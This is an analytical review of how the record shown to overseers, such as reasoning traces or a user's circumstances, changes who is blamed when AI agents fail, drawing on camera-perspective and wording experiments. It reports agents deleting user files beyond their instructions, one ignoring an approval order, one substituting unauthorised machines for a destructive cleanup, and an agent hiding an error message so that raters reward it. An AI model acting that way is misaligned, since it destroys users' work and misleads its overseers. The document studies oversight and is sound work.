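# How the viewpoint shown to an overseer changes who is blamed when an AI system fails

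## The question and the ideas it needs

When an AI system does something harmful, someone usually has to decide whether the fault lies with the model, the user, or the people who built the system and set its permissions. An overseer is any person or model that judges an AI system's conduct in this way. Overseers rarely see everything that happened, only a view, which is some part of the record in some order and form. One overseer may read the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. Another may read about the user's circumstances, which are any facts about the user that bear on whether the response was right, such as their health, money, purpose or earlier messages.

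The choice of view might affect who is blamed for reasons that have little to do with the facts it shows. People tend to think that whatever is most noticeable has more influence. *Illusory Causation in the Courtroom* reviews experiments in which mock jurors thought a suspect more likely to be guilty when the camera had focused on the suspect during the confession. Psychologists call this salience, or more plainly prominence, which here means how much of the overseer's attention one party gets. It is mostly an open question whether prominence also shifts blame between a model and its user.

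### One deletion, two records

In an invented case similar to several real ones, a graduate student asks an agent, a model that can run commands on her computer, to "clean up the thesis folder, I only need the final version". The agent deletes a subfolder of old drafts that also held the only copy of her interview transcripts, which she needed for an appendix.

Someone who opens the reasoning trace first sees the model list the subfolders and write that the drafts have not changed in five months and may include source material. The model then considers asking the student, decides that her instruction already covers the matter, and issues the delete command. To this reader, the loss looks like a choice, because the model wrote down its doubt and went ahead anyway. A more charitable reader could take the same lines as an excuse, since the model did reason from what the student wrote.

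Someone who starts from the student's side learns that the thesis was due the next morning, her disk was nearly full, she had no backup, and an hour earlier she had switched off the agent's approval prompts because they kept interrupting her. Her instruction was eleven words long and didn't mention transcripts. One reader may now put the loss down to haste, while another may see exactly the situation in which a competent assistant asks before deleting anything. It isn't obvious in advance whom either record will lead readers to blame, so it would be a mistake to assume they will blame whoever the record focuses on.

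Wording like the student's is a known hazard. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) sorts the innocent-looking phrasings that steer computer-using agents towards damage. The largest group, with 31 phrasings or about 36 per cent, includes "clean up" and "only the final version", which shift the agent's goal from making something new to leaving a bare workspace. Real users have lost files this way. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, he said that it deleted a folder with roughly 15 years of family photos, which he later recovered with help from Apple. In a screenshot that Futurism quoted, the model explained that its script had removed what it took for a separate, empty folder. The model wrote this explanation after it knew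 the outcome, so an overseer should not treat it as a reasoning trace.

The two records can also differ on the facts. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how the agent OpenClaw purged the emails of a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent lost that instruction when it summarised its conversation history. A reviewer with only her messages would see the agent disobey a plain order, while one with only the agent's later reasoning might find no such order and would perhaps look for the fault in the software that did the summarising.

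Such losses of instructions appear in 28 of the 290 public reports of file misuse analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers named the model as a cause in 168 reports, the harness (the program that runs the model's commands and asks for permission) in 218, and the user's review of those requests in 105. That averages about 1.7 of these causes per report, so a reviewer can often choose which one to blame. The labels, which an agent produced and the researchers checked and refined, record cause and not blame.

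Published accounts of the same series of incidents start in different places. In July 2026 several users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported that it had deleted their files. One of them, the investor Matt Shumer, reported in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* that a sub-agent on a cleanup task had misread the shorthand for his home directory and deleted most of its contents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an explanation from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that begins with the user's settings (full access, no sandbox, no automatic review) and ends with an "honest mistake" by the model. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a summary that an AI system generated from press articles, opens with a model that deleted files autonomously and without authorisation. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting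 Files, Production Data* quotes a developer, Joey Kudish, who had not asked for any cleanup. These accounts differ in their facts as well as their emphasis, and none includes a measure of what its readers concluded.

Onlookers do not always side with the person telling the story. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 of his working files, although he had told it to leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a bot that summarised the replies said they clearly blamed him for neglecting basic development practice. Readers could have blamed him because his post made him prominent, or for the simpler reason that they thought he should have kept better backups.

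### Three ways of overseeing a model

Preference comparisons are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for shaping how a language model behaves. A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. From many such choices a program learns a scoring rule, and training then pushes the model towards responses that score well. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, set out the usual assumption about the rater, who prefers the first response with probability

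P = σ(β(G₁ − G₂)).

Here G₁ and G₂ are the true worth of the two responses, β is how reliably the rater picks the better one, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When the rater sees only part of what the agent did, the rater's estimate of each response's worth replaces G₁ and G₂. In their example, an agent hides an error message while installing software, the rater assumes the installation succeeded, and training rewards the hiding. Their proofs concern missing facts and an idealised rater, not blame. But the mechanism is general, so if a view shifts the rater's estimate for a bad reason, training carries the shift into the model.

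Raters usually see the finished responses but little of the work behind them. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users give a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages the model read. In the thesis case, a rater might compare a cheerful message saying the folder is tidy with a response that asks which drafts to keep.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Debate is meant to help a judge who could not work through a long record alone tell which side's case withstands the other's objections. One debater might argue that the student authorised the deletion, and the other that the agent went beyond her words. The judge may see only the arguments and the passages the debaters choose to quote. The verdict determines which answer the overseers accept and, when debate is part of training, which debater earns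 the reward.

Incident reviewers work after harm has occurred, reconstructing events from whichever logs, reasoning traces, settings and user complaints are available. Automated monitors do some of the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that classifies coding sessions for misbehaviour from the chain of thought, OpenAI's name for the reasoning trace. In one session, a user had authorised the deletion of three remote machines. The model could not find them, substituted three others without asking, and ran a destructive cleanup on those. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might have been lost.

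A review mostly affects what gets fixed, and sometimes who pays. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that after the July deletions, OpenAI was updating its documentation, steering users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards. The first two measures are meant to change what users do, while the safeguards change the product. A reviewer who blamed only the users or only the product might have proposed only the measures for that side. Reviewers can also find fault with whoever set up the task. In an account of outside cyber evaluations, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, which ran one of the tests, identified the lack of explicit rules about internet use as a potential contributing cause.

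### Cause, intent, blame and quality

Studies of AI failures ask at least four different questions, and an answer to one of them is weak evidence about the others.

- Cause: did this party's act help to bring about the loss? The agent's command did. So did the student's message, since without it the transcripts would still exist.
- Intent: did the party mean to do it? The agent meant to delete the folder. Nothing suggests that it meant to destroy something she needed.
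- Blame: does the party deserve criticism, after allowing for excuses, duties and the power to prevent the harm?
- Quality or safety: was the response a good one, whoever was at fault? A rater can mark the deletion as far worse than a clarifying question and still think the student brought it on herself.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, treat responsibility as a step between causing harm and being blamed for it. By their definitions, a party that causes harm can bear little responsibility for it, for example because it was coerced, and a party that is responsible can escape blame because it had a good justification. They also tie intention to the act, not its outcome. If a questionnaire has only the question "was it intentional?", readers have to guess whether it refers to the act or the outcome, and in the thesis case their answer depends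 on that guess.

People distinguish cause from blame when an experiment asks about each separately. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people short stories in which a user and an AI system end up hacking bank accounts, and asked them to rate each party's cause and blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the AI 62 for cause and 47 for blame, and the user 82 and 87. The gap between the two was about 20 points on cause and 39 on blame, so using the causal ratings as a stand-in for blame would have missed about half of the blame gap. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, participants rated the AI higher than the user on both, with 80 for cause and 74 for blame.

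Because each party had its own scale, those blame scores can add up to more than 100. A fault share, by contrast, is the part of the blame, from 0 to 100 per cent, that an overseer gives to one party, so giving one party more leaves less for the others. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected fault shares from 199 people in the United States who acted as mock jurors. In one of the four scenarios, an AI system deleted business data. One juror gave the system 65 per cent because it had not checked with anyone first. Another gave it 35 per cent because "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". Both had read the same description, so readers disagree a good deal even when the viewpoint stays the same.

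The same study gives some idea of what determines each party's share of fault. The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, intent, duty to prevent the harm and capacity to prevent it. When both parties in a pair had caused harm unintentionally, the one with more of the duty and capacity received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of pairs, against about 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs. The factors therefore predict who gets more blame much better than they predict how much. Prominence and noise could each explain some of the remaining variation.

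The answer options also affect who is blamed. Nguyen and colleagues told jurors that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and took it off the list of options. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, jurors then moved some of its share to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company that deployed the system.

Classifications in use tend to combine these questions. On OpenAI's scale for its monitor, severity level 3 covers misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, which is largely a judgment of the conduct from the user's side. Level 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, which is a judgment of intent. The AI Incident Database separates the questions more clearly. Its entry on the family photos has one field for the entity described in reports as the main cause ("AI") and another for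 intent ("Unintentional"). But neither field measures blame, a program filled in both, and the entry relies on one press report.

### Emphasis and information

An information effect is a change in assigned fault that is justified by relevant facts the view adds. A viewpoint effect is a change that comes from the view's emphasis and not from any relevant fact it adds. If a reviewer learns from the view that the student had mentioned the transcripts to the agent that morning, and so assigns more fault to the model, the change is an information effect. If the reviewer already knew this and assigns more fault to the model only because the student's messages now fill the first three pages, the change is a viewpoint effect.

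Neither definition requires a correct fault share to compare against. This is useful because, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues, failures in systems of several agents often have more than one defensible attribution. Overseers may reasonably disagree over the thesis folder, but it is a problem if the page order determines which reasonable answer they give.

A short search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment that varied both the reasoning trace and the user's circumstances and measured blame, though one may exist. Studies by Carro and Lagnado and by Nguyen and colleagues measured how people assign blame, but they changed the facts of the story or the rules for assigning fault and did not vary the emphasis. The camera experiments did vary the emphasis, but in cases without an AI system. Most of the available evidence on preference ratings,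 debates and incident reviews concerns something close to blame, such as which response a rater prefers or whether a model judge reverses its verdict.

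## What the camera experiments found

The best evidence that emphasis can change a judgment comes from experiments in which everyone judged the same event and the researchers changed little except the camera angle. The participants were all human, and the researchers mostly asked them about cause, coercion or intent, which are close to blame but not the same. Researchers asked directly how much blame somebody deserved in only one experiment, which was on police body cameras.

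### A choice of seats

In 1975 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske seated observers at different points around two people having a casual conversation. Afterwards each observer rated how much influence each speaker had had on the exchange. Observers gave higher ratings to the speaker they were facing. Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues, in *Attributional Complexity and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, describe this as the first systematic demonstration of illusory causation in a social setting. Illusory causation means crediting whatever is most noticeable with more influence than it had.

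Where observers sat affected what information they had, as well as which speaker was most prominent to them. An observer facing one speaker could see that speaker's smiles and hesitations and might miss the other's. But all the observers heard the same words, and a better view of one speaker's face doesn't seem to be evidence that the speaker was steering the conversation.

The effect also appears when the camera angle, rather than the observer's seat, determines the viewpoint. In *Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter, Geers and colleagues (2001) review 15 studies from their own laboratory. One repeated Taylor and Fiske's design with cameras. Two students had a five-minute conversation in which each asked the same number of questions. The researchers showed it to 104 volunteers, with the camera on one speaker, the other, or both. The volunteers rated how much each speaker had set the tone, determined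 the kind of information that came up, and caused the partner's behavior. They attributed relatively more influence to the speaker they could see best.

*Videotape and the attribution process* (Storms, 1973) had already used videotape to swap people's points of view. According to McGraw Hill's *Activity 6.1 Differing Perspectives*, a textbook exercise on the study, each participant sat facing another student. A camera beside the participant filmed the other student, while an observer and a second camera beside the other student faced the participant. Some participants and observers then watched a tape filmed from the opposite position before judging whether the participant's behaviour came from personal characteristics or from the situation; the others made the same judgement without seeing one. Observers who saw the participant's view became less inclined to explain the behaviour by character,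 while participants who watched themselves became more inclined to do so.

Storms wanted to reverse the actor-observer asymmetry, the tendency to explain one's own behaviour by the situation and other people's by their character. The evidence for that asymmetry has not held up well. *Effects of Time and Perceptual Orientation on Actors' and Observers' Attributions*, a 1984 attempt to recreate Storms's result, calls some of his findings equivocal. It used a simpler design and a co-ordination task for which the starting difference between actors and observers was in the opposite direction.

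In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle pooled 173 published studies of the actor-observer asymmetry and found almost no effect on average. Depending on the measure, the average effect ranged from −0.016 to 0.095 in units of d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. The asymmetry did appear for negative events, but it reversed for positive ones, so people may be protecting their own image more than reporting what they can see. Because failures of AI systems are negative events, Malle's result does not rule out the asymmetry there, but it does make Storms's experiment a weak basis for a general rule about viewpoint. Taylor and Fiske's finding is less affected by this problem because they compared observers with other observers, none of whom had a reputation to defend.

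### One confession, three cameras

Lassiter and Irvine (1986), in *Videotaped Confessions*, applied the question to police interviews, where the camera usually points at the suspect. They staged an interrogation in which a detective accuses a woman of shoplifting, and she denies it but eventually confesses. Three cameras ran at once. One filmed the suspect from over the detective's shoulder, one filmed the detective from over the suspect's shoulder, and one filmed both from the side. The side view has equal focus, meaning it gives each party the same prominence. Twenty-four students, eight per tape, then rated how much the detective had coerced the suspect into confessing.

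On a nine-point scale, the students rated the coercion at 3.13 when the camera was on the suspect, 4.75 with equal focus, and 6.75 when it was on the detective. Students who saw mainly the suspect were also the most likely to attribute her behaviour during the interview, such as her nervousness, to her character. All three groups were about equally confident in their ratings, at between 6.6 and 6.9 out of nine, which suggests that the students who could hardly see her face were not simply reluctant to call her confession voluntary. Only eight people watched each tape, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

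When the suspect was more prominent on camera, her confession looked more freely given to these students, and a freely given confession counts against the person who gave it. Prominence therefore led to blame indirectly, through the confession, rather than by directly making her look like a worse person or a more likely thief.

The first experiment also left unclear which of the three views was misleading. In a second experiment, Lassiter and colleagues added an audiotape and a transcript, the forms in which courts had traditionally received confessions, and used three new interrogations about rape, drug trafficking and burglary. The 172 participants rated voluntariness on an index from 3 to 27. The suspect-focus tape scored 17.32, against 14.27 for equal focus, 14.75 for audio and 15.42 for the transcript. The last three did not differ reliably from one another, which suggests that the suspect-focus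 tape was the misleading one. No format is sure to give an accurate impression, but agreement among three quite different ones is about as good a benchmark as this kind of research can offer. The format did not reliably affect how likely participants thought it was that the suspect was guilty.

Camera angle affected ratings of both voluntariness and guilt in a larger experiment with 362 people, who discussed the confession in groups of five or six before rating it. The average voluntariness rating was 18.48 with the camera on the detective and 20.97 with it on the suspect, and audio and transcript were again close to equal focus. On a nine-point scale for guilt, the suspect-focus tape scored 8.22, equal focus 8.13 and the detective-focus tape 7.55. Nearly all the difference in guilt ratings therefore came from the detective-focus tape, which few police forces would ever make. The researchers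 looked informally at the discussions and found that no one had mentioned the camera angle.

These interrogations lasted under five minutes, and irrelevant influences might matter more in a short recording. Lassiter and colleagues therefore re-created about 30 minutes of the real interrogation of Bradley Page, a college student whose disputed confession was the main evidence in his manslaughter conviction. Many experts believe the police had manipulated him. The effect was just as strong. The 86 viewers also recommended a sentence on a scale from one (the minimum) to nine (the maximum), and their average was 6.57 with the camera on the detective and 7.72 with it on the suspect. When 91 other students watched the same re-creation and had to choose between guilty and not guilty, 96 per cent of those who saw mainly the suspect found him guilty, compared with 83 per cent of those who saw the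 suspect and detective equally. The camera's focus influenced students who tended to think about causes in more complex ways as much as it influenced the rest.

The camera angle had no detectable effect on whether people believed the confession. Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues (2001), in *Criminal Confessions on Videotape*, asked 138 students about both voluntariness and credibility. Students rated the confession as more voluntary when the camera was on the suspect (d = 0.35), but slightly less credible, at 14.18 against 14.55 for equal focus, a difference well within chance. A better view of the suspect's face therefore did not make him seem more honest, so something else must explain the change in voluntariness. The experiment had no detective-focus tape, so it did not test whether hiding the suspect's face almost entirely would make a confession less believable. Its credibility result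 is hard to reconcile with an article on Ohio Forum, which reports that leaving the interrogator out of the picture makes jurors more likely to believe that a confession is true.

All these experiments used simulated interrogations. Lassiter, Ware and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of the Camera Perspective Bias in Authentic Videotaped Interrogations*, used police recordings of actual suspects. In one of their two experiments, they edited a single equal-focus recording into a suspect-focus version and an interrogator-focus version. Judgments of voluntariness and guilt still depended on the version. This is similar to cropping a record before review, since the editing only removes one party from the picture.

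Experience does not seem to protect people much from the bias. According to the Ohio Forum article, one study found it even in professionals such as judges and police. *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions*, by Lassiter, Geers and colleagues, also found the effect in full simulated trials, and *Accountability and the Camera Perspective Bias in Videotaped Confessions*, by Lassiter, Munhall and colleagues, found it among people who expected to justify their decision to a judge. The main weakness of this literature is that so much of it comes from one laboratory and concerns one kind of event.

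### Police body cameras

Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*, used different footage to study the same question. A camera on an officer's chest shows what is in front of the officer but little of the officer, while a dashboard camera shows the officer's whole body from outside. In 393 police videos from YouTube, the officer wearing a body camera was on screen 37 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for officers in dashboard footage. If prominence on screen matters, the officer should seem less responsible in body camera footage.

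The researchers ran eight experiments with 2,119 people in total, all using silent video. In the first, 250 people watched two police shootings and an officer breaking a suspect's car window, either all from body cameras or all from dashboard cameras. They rated on seven-point scales whether the officer had acted intentionally, how much blame he deserved and how severely he should be punished. Body-camera viewers gave lower ratings on all three, and the effect was larger for blame (d = 0.63) and punishment (d = 0.76) than for intent (d = 0.43). This is the most direct evidence from any of the camera studies that camera viewpoint can change blame. The researchers did not ask about blame in the other seven experiments.

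It is hard to control what each camera picks up in real incidents, so the second and third experiments used staged six-second clips in which one person bumps into another while both kinds of camera record. The person wearing the body camera always did the bumping, and the researchers swapped the actors' roles between versions. Body-camera viewers again saw less intent than viewers of the other footage, with ratings of 2.66 versus 3.25 for male actors and 2.79 versus 3.58 for female actors. Pooling all eight experiments gave a correlation of 0.30 between the type of view and the intent rating (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.38), so the view accounts for about nine per cent of the variation in the ratings. That is a considerable share for something that should have no effect, though it leaves plenty of room for the influence of other things people notice and believe.

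Other researchers have had less consistent results. In the first study in *Look there!* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2019), people who watched body-camera footage thought the officer's behaviour more justified, and chose more lenient punishments, than people who watched surveillance footage of the same encounter. The second study compared body-camera footage with bystanders' footage of four encounters, and the body-camera footage favoured the officer in only one. The researchers concluded that the bias arises specifically when an officer uses his or her own body to apprehend somebody. For predicting the size of a viewpoint effect in a new setting, the one-in-four result is probably as important as the pooled correlation.

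### Sympathy, attention or information

A body camera shows an event roughly as the officer saw it, so viewers might adopt his motives and blame him less. People generally want to avoid blame for bad outcomes, and viewers who share the officer's viewpoint may want him to avoid it too. Turner and colleagues tested this motive account twice.

In the fourth experiment, half of the 348 participants were told to imagine what the officer was thinking and what they would think in his place. If body-camera footage already makes viewers do this, giving the instruction to viewers of both cameras should narrow the gap between the cameras. Instead, the gap was larger with the instruction (0.82 points) than without it (0.56), although that difference could easily be due to chance. A separate check showed that viewers did follow the instruction, so the result is unlikely to be due to people ignoring it.

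The fifth experiment varied the outcome. Some of the 260 participants read that the broken car window had injured a baby and that the man who was shot was innocent and a father of two. The others read only that the officer was dealing with a suspect. If the wish to avoid blame drives the effect, the gap between the cameras should appear only when there is something to be blamed for. The gap was 0.47 points for the bad outcomes and 0.23 for the neutral ones. These gaps did not differ significantly, which Turner and colleagues count against the motive account. But one gap is twice the other, and an experiment of this size could miss a modest difference, so the fourth experiment is better evidence than this one.

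Another possible explanation is that the camera view affects attention while people are watching. In several studies, Lassiter and colleagues gave viewers two buttons, one for each person on screen, and asked them to press a person's button whenever that person did something meaningful. Viewers pressed relatively more often for whichever person the camera favoured. After the researchers controlled for button presses, the camera had no reliable direct effect on who seemed to be the cause. People seem to divide a prominent person's behaviour into more separate actions, and then treat the person who did more things as the cause.

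A simpler possibility is that people remember more about whoever they could see, and judge from memory. In an experiment with 66 viewers, recall and button presses each independently accounted for part of the effect. All of this evidence is correlational, so people might press a button more often for someone they already regard as the cause.

*Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) reports three experiments that interfered with attention directly. Before watching a confession, participants saw a photograph of the suspect's apparent victim. Some had to keep picturing the victim while they watched, which uses the same mental resources as looking. Others had to rehearse an eight-digit number, which is also demanding but doesn't use imagery. Picturing the victim disrupted the camera bias, but rehearsing the number did not. If the bias came from lazy thinking, the number should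 have changed it too. Picturing a victim might affect judgments of a suspect for reasons unrelated to vision, but these experiments are still stronger evidence for the attention account than the button presses.

The third explanation, and the hardest to exclude, is that different angles show different facts. Turner and colleagues encountered this problem in their sixth and seventh experiments, which they designed to test attention. They filmed actors tipping over a cup, dropping a magazine, kicking over a bin and pulling down a stuffed animal. One body-camera version showed nothing of the actor. Another, with the camera on the actor's shoulder, included the arms or feet. The 308 participants in the sixth experiment rated intent at 4.97 out of seven when no part of the actor was visible and 6.46 when the arms or feet were, nearly the same as the 6.40 for footage from outside.

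The attention account predicts this result, but a viewer who sees a cup fall over and no hand also has good reason to be less sure that anyone meant to tip it. The actors did all four things on purpose, so the viewers who could see their limbs also judged intent more accurately. Much of this change may therefore come from the information each view gave.

In the seventh experiment, 425 people watched the same sort of clips, and some saw the version without limbs together with the actor's name and photograph. This condition comes closest to emphasizing the actor without adding any relevant fact, and it barely changed ratings of intent. They were 5.42 without the name and photograph and 5.48 with them, compared with 6.58 when the limbs were visible. Turner and colleagues had expected the reminder to have an effect. They suggest that moving images matter more because they show how the incident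 unfolds and perhaps hint at the actor's state of mind, which comes close to conceding that information explains part of the effect. The still photograph may also have failed to hold viewers' attention once the action began.

Across all 26 videos in the eight experiments, the share of time the actor spent on screen predicted the intent ratings, and once the researchers controlled for it, camera type no longer did. This result fits either account, because more time on screen both draws attention to the actor and gives viewers more information. Jones and colleagues also offer both explanations for their own result. They say that the civilian is easier to see than the officer in body-camera footage, and that a camera on the officer's uniform cannot properly capture some of the officer's movements.

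The available facts cannot fully explain people's judgments, which can differ even when those facts are the same. In the 2006 experiments, both interference groups had the same footage, but only one showed the bias. *Effect of memory perspective on retrospective causal attributions* reports two experiments in which people had a conversation and returned three weeks later to explain how they had behaved in it. Those who remembered it as if watching themselves from outside attributed more of their behaviour to disposition than those who remembered it through their own eyes. This was also true when the researchers told them which perspective to use. The researchers showed them nothing new, although a different perspective in memory could still bring different details to mind.

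### Intent and indictment

Turner and colleagues' eighth experiment used 203 people in Chicago who qualified for jury duty. Everyone read a police report about a driver who had stopped in traffic. An officer knocked on the car window, and the startled driver accelerated and crashed. One group read only the report, while the others also watched footage of the incident from either a body camera or a dashboard camera. Participants rated the officer's intent and decided whether to indict him on each of four charges.

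| Evidence | Intent (1 to 7) | Assault | Battery | Aggravated battery | Official misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 2.10 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 78.5% |
| Report and body camera | 3.09 | 48.6% | 52.8% | 48.6% | 65.3% |
| Report and dashboard camera | 3.63 | 70.6% | 69.1% | 60.3% | 79.4% |

As the earlier experiments would suggest, body-camera viewers saw less intent than dashboard viewers and were less willing to indict, although the differences on official misconduct could be due to chance. Puzzlingly, the people who had only read the report saw the least intent of any group, yet chose to indict more often than body-camera viewers on all four charges and more often than dashboard viewers on three.

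Contrary to what Turner and colleagues expected, body-camera footage did not lower judgments of intent below the level of the written report. Those judgments only weakly predicted indictment. The researchers suspect that readers imagined a different incident from the one in the video. If so, readers may have pictured a careless officer causing a worse crash, and thought that this justified a charge even without much intent. The researchers did not ask readers what they had pictured.

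The result makes it risky to treat intent ratings as a stand-in for blame or punishment, even within a single experiment. In the confession studies, people who read a verbatim transcript gave much the same ratings as people who watched an equal-focus tape. But people who read an officer's report of the crash gave lower intent ratings than people who watched either video, and on most charges they indicted more often. A written account is therefore not automatically a neutral baseline for the other versions.

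## Written records: emphasis or information?

Overseers of AI systems mostly read text, which has no camera angle, but a transcript can still make one party more prominent than another in at least four ways.

The most obvious form of emphasis is the share of the text that each party takes up. If the agent's reasoning trace in the thesis case runs to 400 words, against the student's eleven, the agent wrote about 97 per cent of what a reviewer reads. Position may matter too, since the student's messages could appear on the first page or the tenth. The grammatical subject may also matter. "The agent deleted the drafts" says who acted, while "the drafts disappeared during the cleanup" doesn't. A record is also usually written from one party's point of view, such as the model's in a trace or the user's in a complaint.

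None of these is quite equivalent to time on screen. Video runs at a fixed speed, but a reader can skim 400 words of reasoning and stop at one damning line, so the share of the text is only a rough guide to prominence.

### Who is the subject of the verb

The best evidence that wording changes blame concerns the grammatical subject. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 students one of two accounts of an accidental restaurant fire. The first said that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", and the second that "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". Students who read the first account blamed her more than those who read the second (4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale) and thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689).

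This may not be purely a matter of emphasis. "She toppled the candle" arguably gives information that "the candle toppled" leaves out. A writer's choice between the two can also be a clue to what the writer believes. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports that people who watched an event and thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to describe it in the first way. If witnesses generally do this, a reader who takes such wording as a hint about intent is not simply being misled.

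Fausey and Boroditsky's third experiment reduces this problem, because many participants could check the written account against a video. It used the 2004 Super Bowl half-time show, in which the singer Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. The 589 participants read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore", and some also watched the video, before or after reading. They then divided 100 per cent of the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake received 38.8 per cent when he was the subject of the verb and 30.5 per cent when he wasn't. Watching the video did not detectably change the effect of the wording.

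Nearly all of those eight points came from chance, whose share was 33.9 per cent with the first wording and 42.9 per cent with the second. Jackson's share hardly changed. In this case, the wording affected how much blame went to people rather than chance, but did not shift blame from one person to the other. An overseer dividing blame between a model and its user faces a different choice, and wording might influence it less.

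Wording affects penalties even when readers are told how blameworthy somebody is. In the second experiment, 179 students learned that an independent panel had given Mrs Smith a low, medium or high score for blame. The score strongly influenced how much they thought she should pay, but the wording still added about $153. The wording of an incident report could have a similar effect even if the report includes an official severity rating.

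The finding has held up fairly well. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two experiments and got the original results with American readers. Croatian students reading in Croatian showed a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine.

Similar patterns appear in real disputes but are harder to interpret. In the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 77 per cent of cases containing the phrase "burned it" and 57 per cent of those containing "it burned". Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, studied more than 22,000 posts on a forum where people describe a conflict and other users judge whether the poster was in the wrong. Verdicts varied with how often posters wrote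 about themselves in the passive voice, as the person acting, or as the person acted upon. But guilty people may have different events to describe, so neither pattern shows that the wording caused the verdict.

### Two predictions about a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is difficult to compare with the camera experiments because it resembles two opposite kinds of footage.

In one respect, a trace is like a camera pointed at the model, because the model is the subject of most of its sentences. A deletion that would take up one line in a log appears in the trace as a series of acts, including a doubt and a decision not to ask. In the studies by Lassiter and colleagues, viewers gave more causal credit to people whose behaviour they had divided into more actions. A trace already divides the model's behaviour this way, so if the comparison holds, showing the trace should increase the blame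 given to the model.

In another respect, the written record is like a body camera, because it shows the situation as the model encountered it. The reader sees only a short instruction and a folder of old drafts, so the deletion may look like an understandable mistake. Turner and colleagues found that people who watched body-camera footage blamed the officer less. If the comparison holds, people who read the record should blame the model less.

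The camera evidence weakly suggests that a trace would increase the blame placed on the model. If body cameras helped officers mainly by keeping them off screen, as Turner and colleagues think, a trace lacks that advantage, because it shows the model as well as its surroundings. But the footage was silent, so viewers never got the officer's reasons in words, and the analogy is too weak to justify choosing an oversight procedure.

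The trace's contents may matter more than either comparison. The trace in the thesis case includes a sign that the agent noticed the danger and an excuse for going ahead, and either may be a fair reason to adjust the blame. A trace can also make the model more prominent while supplying an excuse, so if an experiment finds that showing a trace makes no difference to blame, two real effects may have cancelled each other out.

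Learning about an AI system's motives does not always lead readers to blame it more. In one version of Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story, the AI reasons that money would give it more influence over society, and so sets its own goal. Participants rated that AI's blame at 73 out of 100, almost the same as for the AI whose user had asked only for money. The user's blame was also nearly the same in both stories, at 49 and 50. Readers seem to have made little of the AI's very damning motive, perhaps because the hacking had already settled their view. The stories differed in their facts as well as their emphasis, so the comparison cannot show the effect of emphasis alone.

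### The user's circumstances

Details of the user's circumstances lead to the same two predictions. The thesis deadline, the full disk and the missing backup keep attention on the student, which might make her seem more responsible. They also show the evening as she experienced it, which might make her haste easier to forgive. As with the trace, some details are relevant in themselves, such as her switching off the approval prompts, which counts against her.

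The deadline may excuse the student whether or not she mentioned it, but it bears on the agent's conduct only if the agent could have known about it. An overseer who learns of the deadline and marks the agent down for ignoring it may be relying on a fact the agent never had. In that case, the change in fault isn't an information effect because it is unjustified, even though the fact is true and new to the overseer.

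People can assign some of the blame to circumstances when they are aware of them. Hsiung, León and colleagues (2023), in *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event*, had 55 people carry a weighted box along a path with a partner, and some of them encountered an unexpected event on the way. Those people blamed themselves, their partner and the event about equally for the poor result. The others tended to blame themselves, although the researchers had expected them to blame the partner, whose actions they thought would be more noticeable. The study involved no AI system, and the two groups faced different circumstances, not different descriptions of the same ones, so it is evidence about circumstances and not about emphasis.

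Putting the student's circumstances in the file might not be enough to make a reviewer use them. People tend to explain conduct by the person's character instead of the situation, which is called correspondence bias. Hsiung and colleagues consider whether this happens only because people have not heard about the situation, but they cite a 2010 study by Moore and colleagues in which the bias persisted even though people knew about the behaviour and the situation with equal clarity and in the same format.

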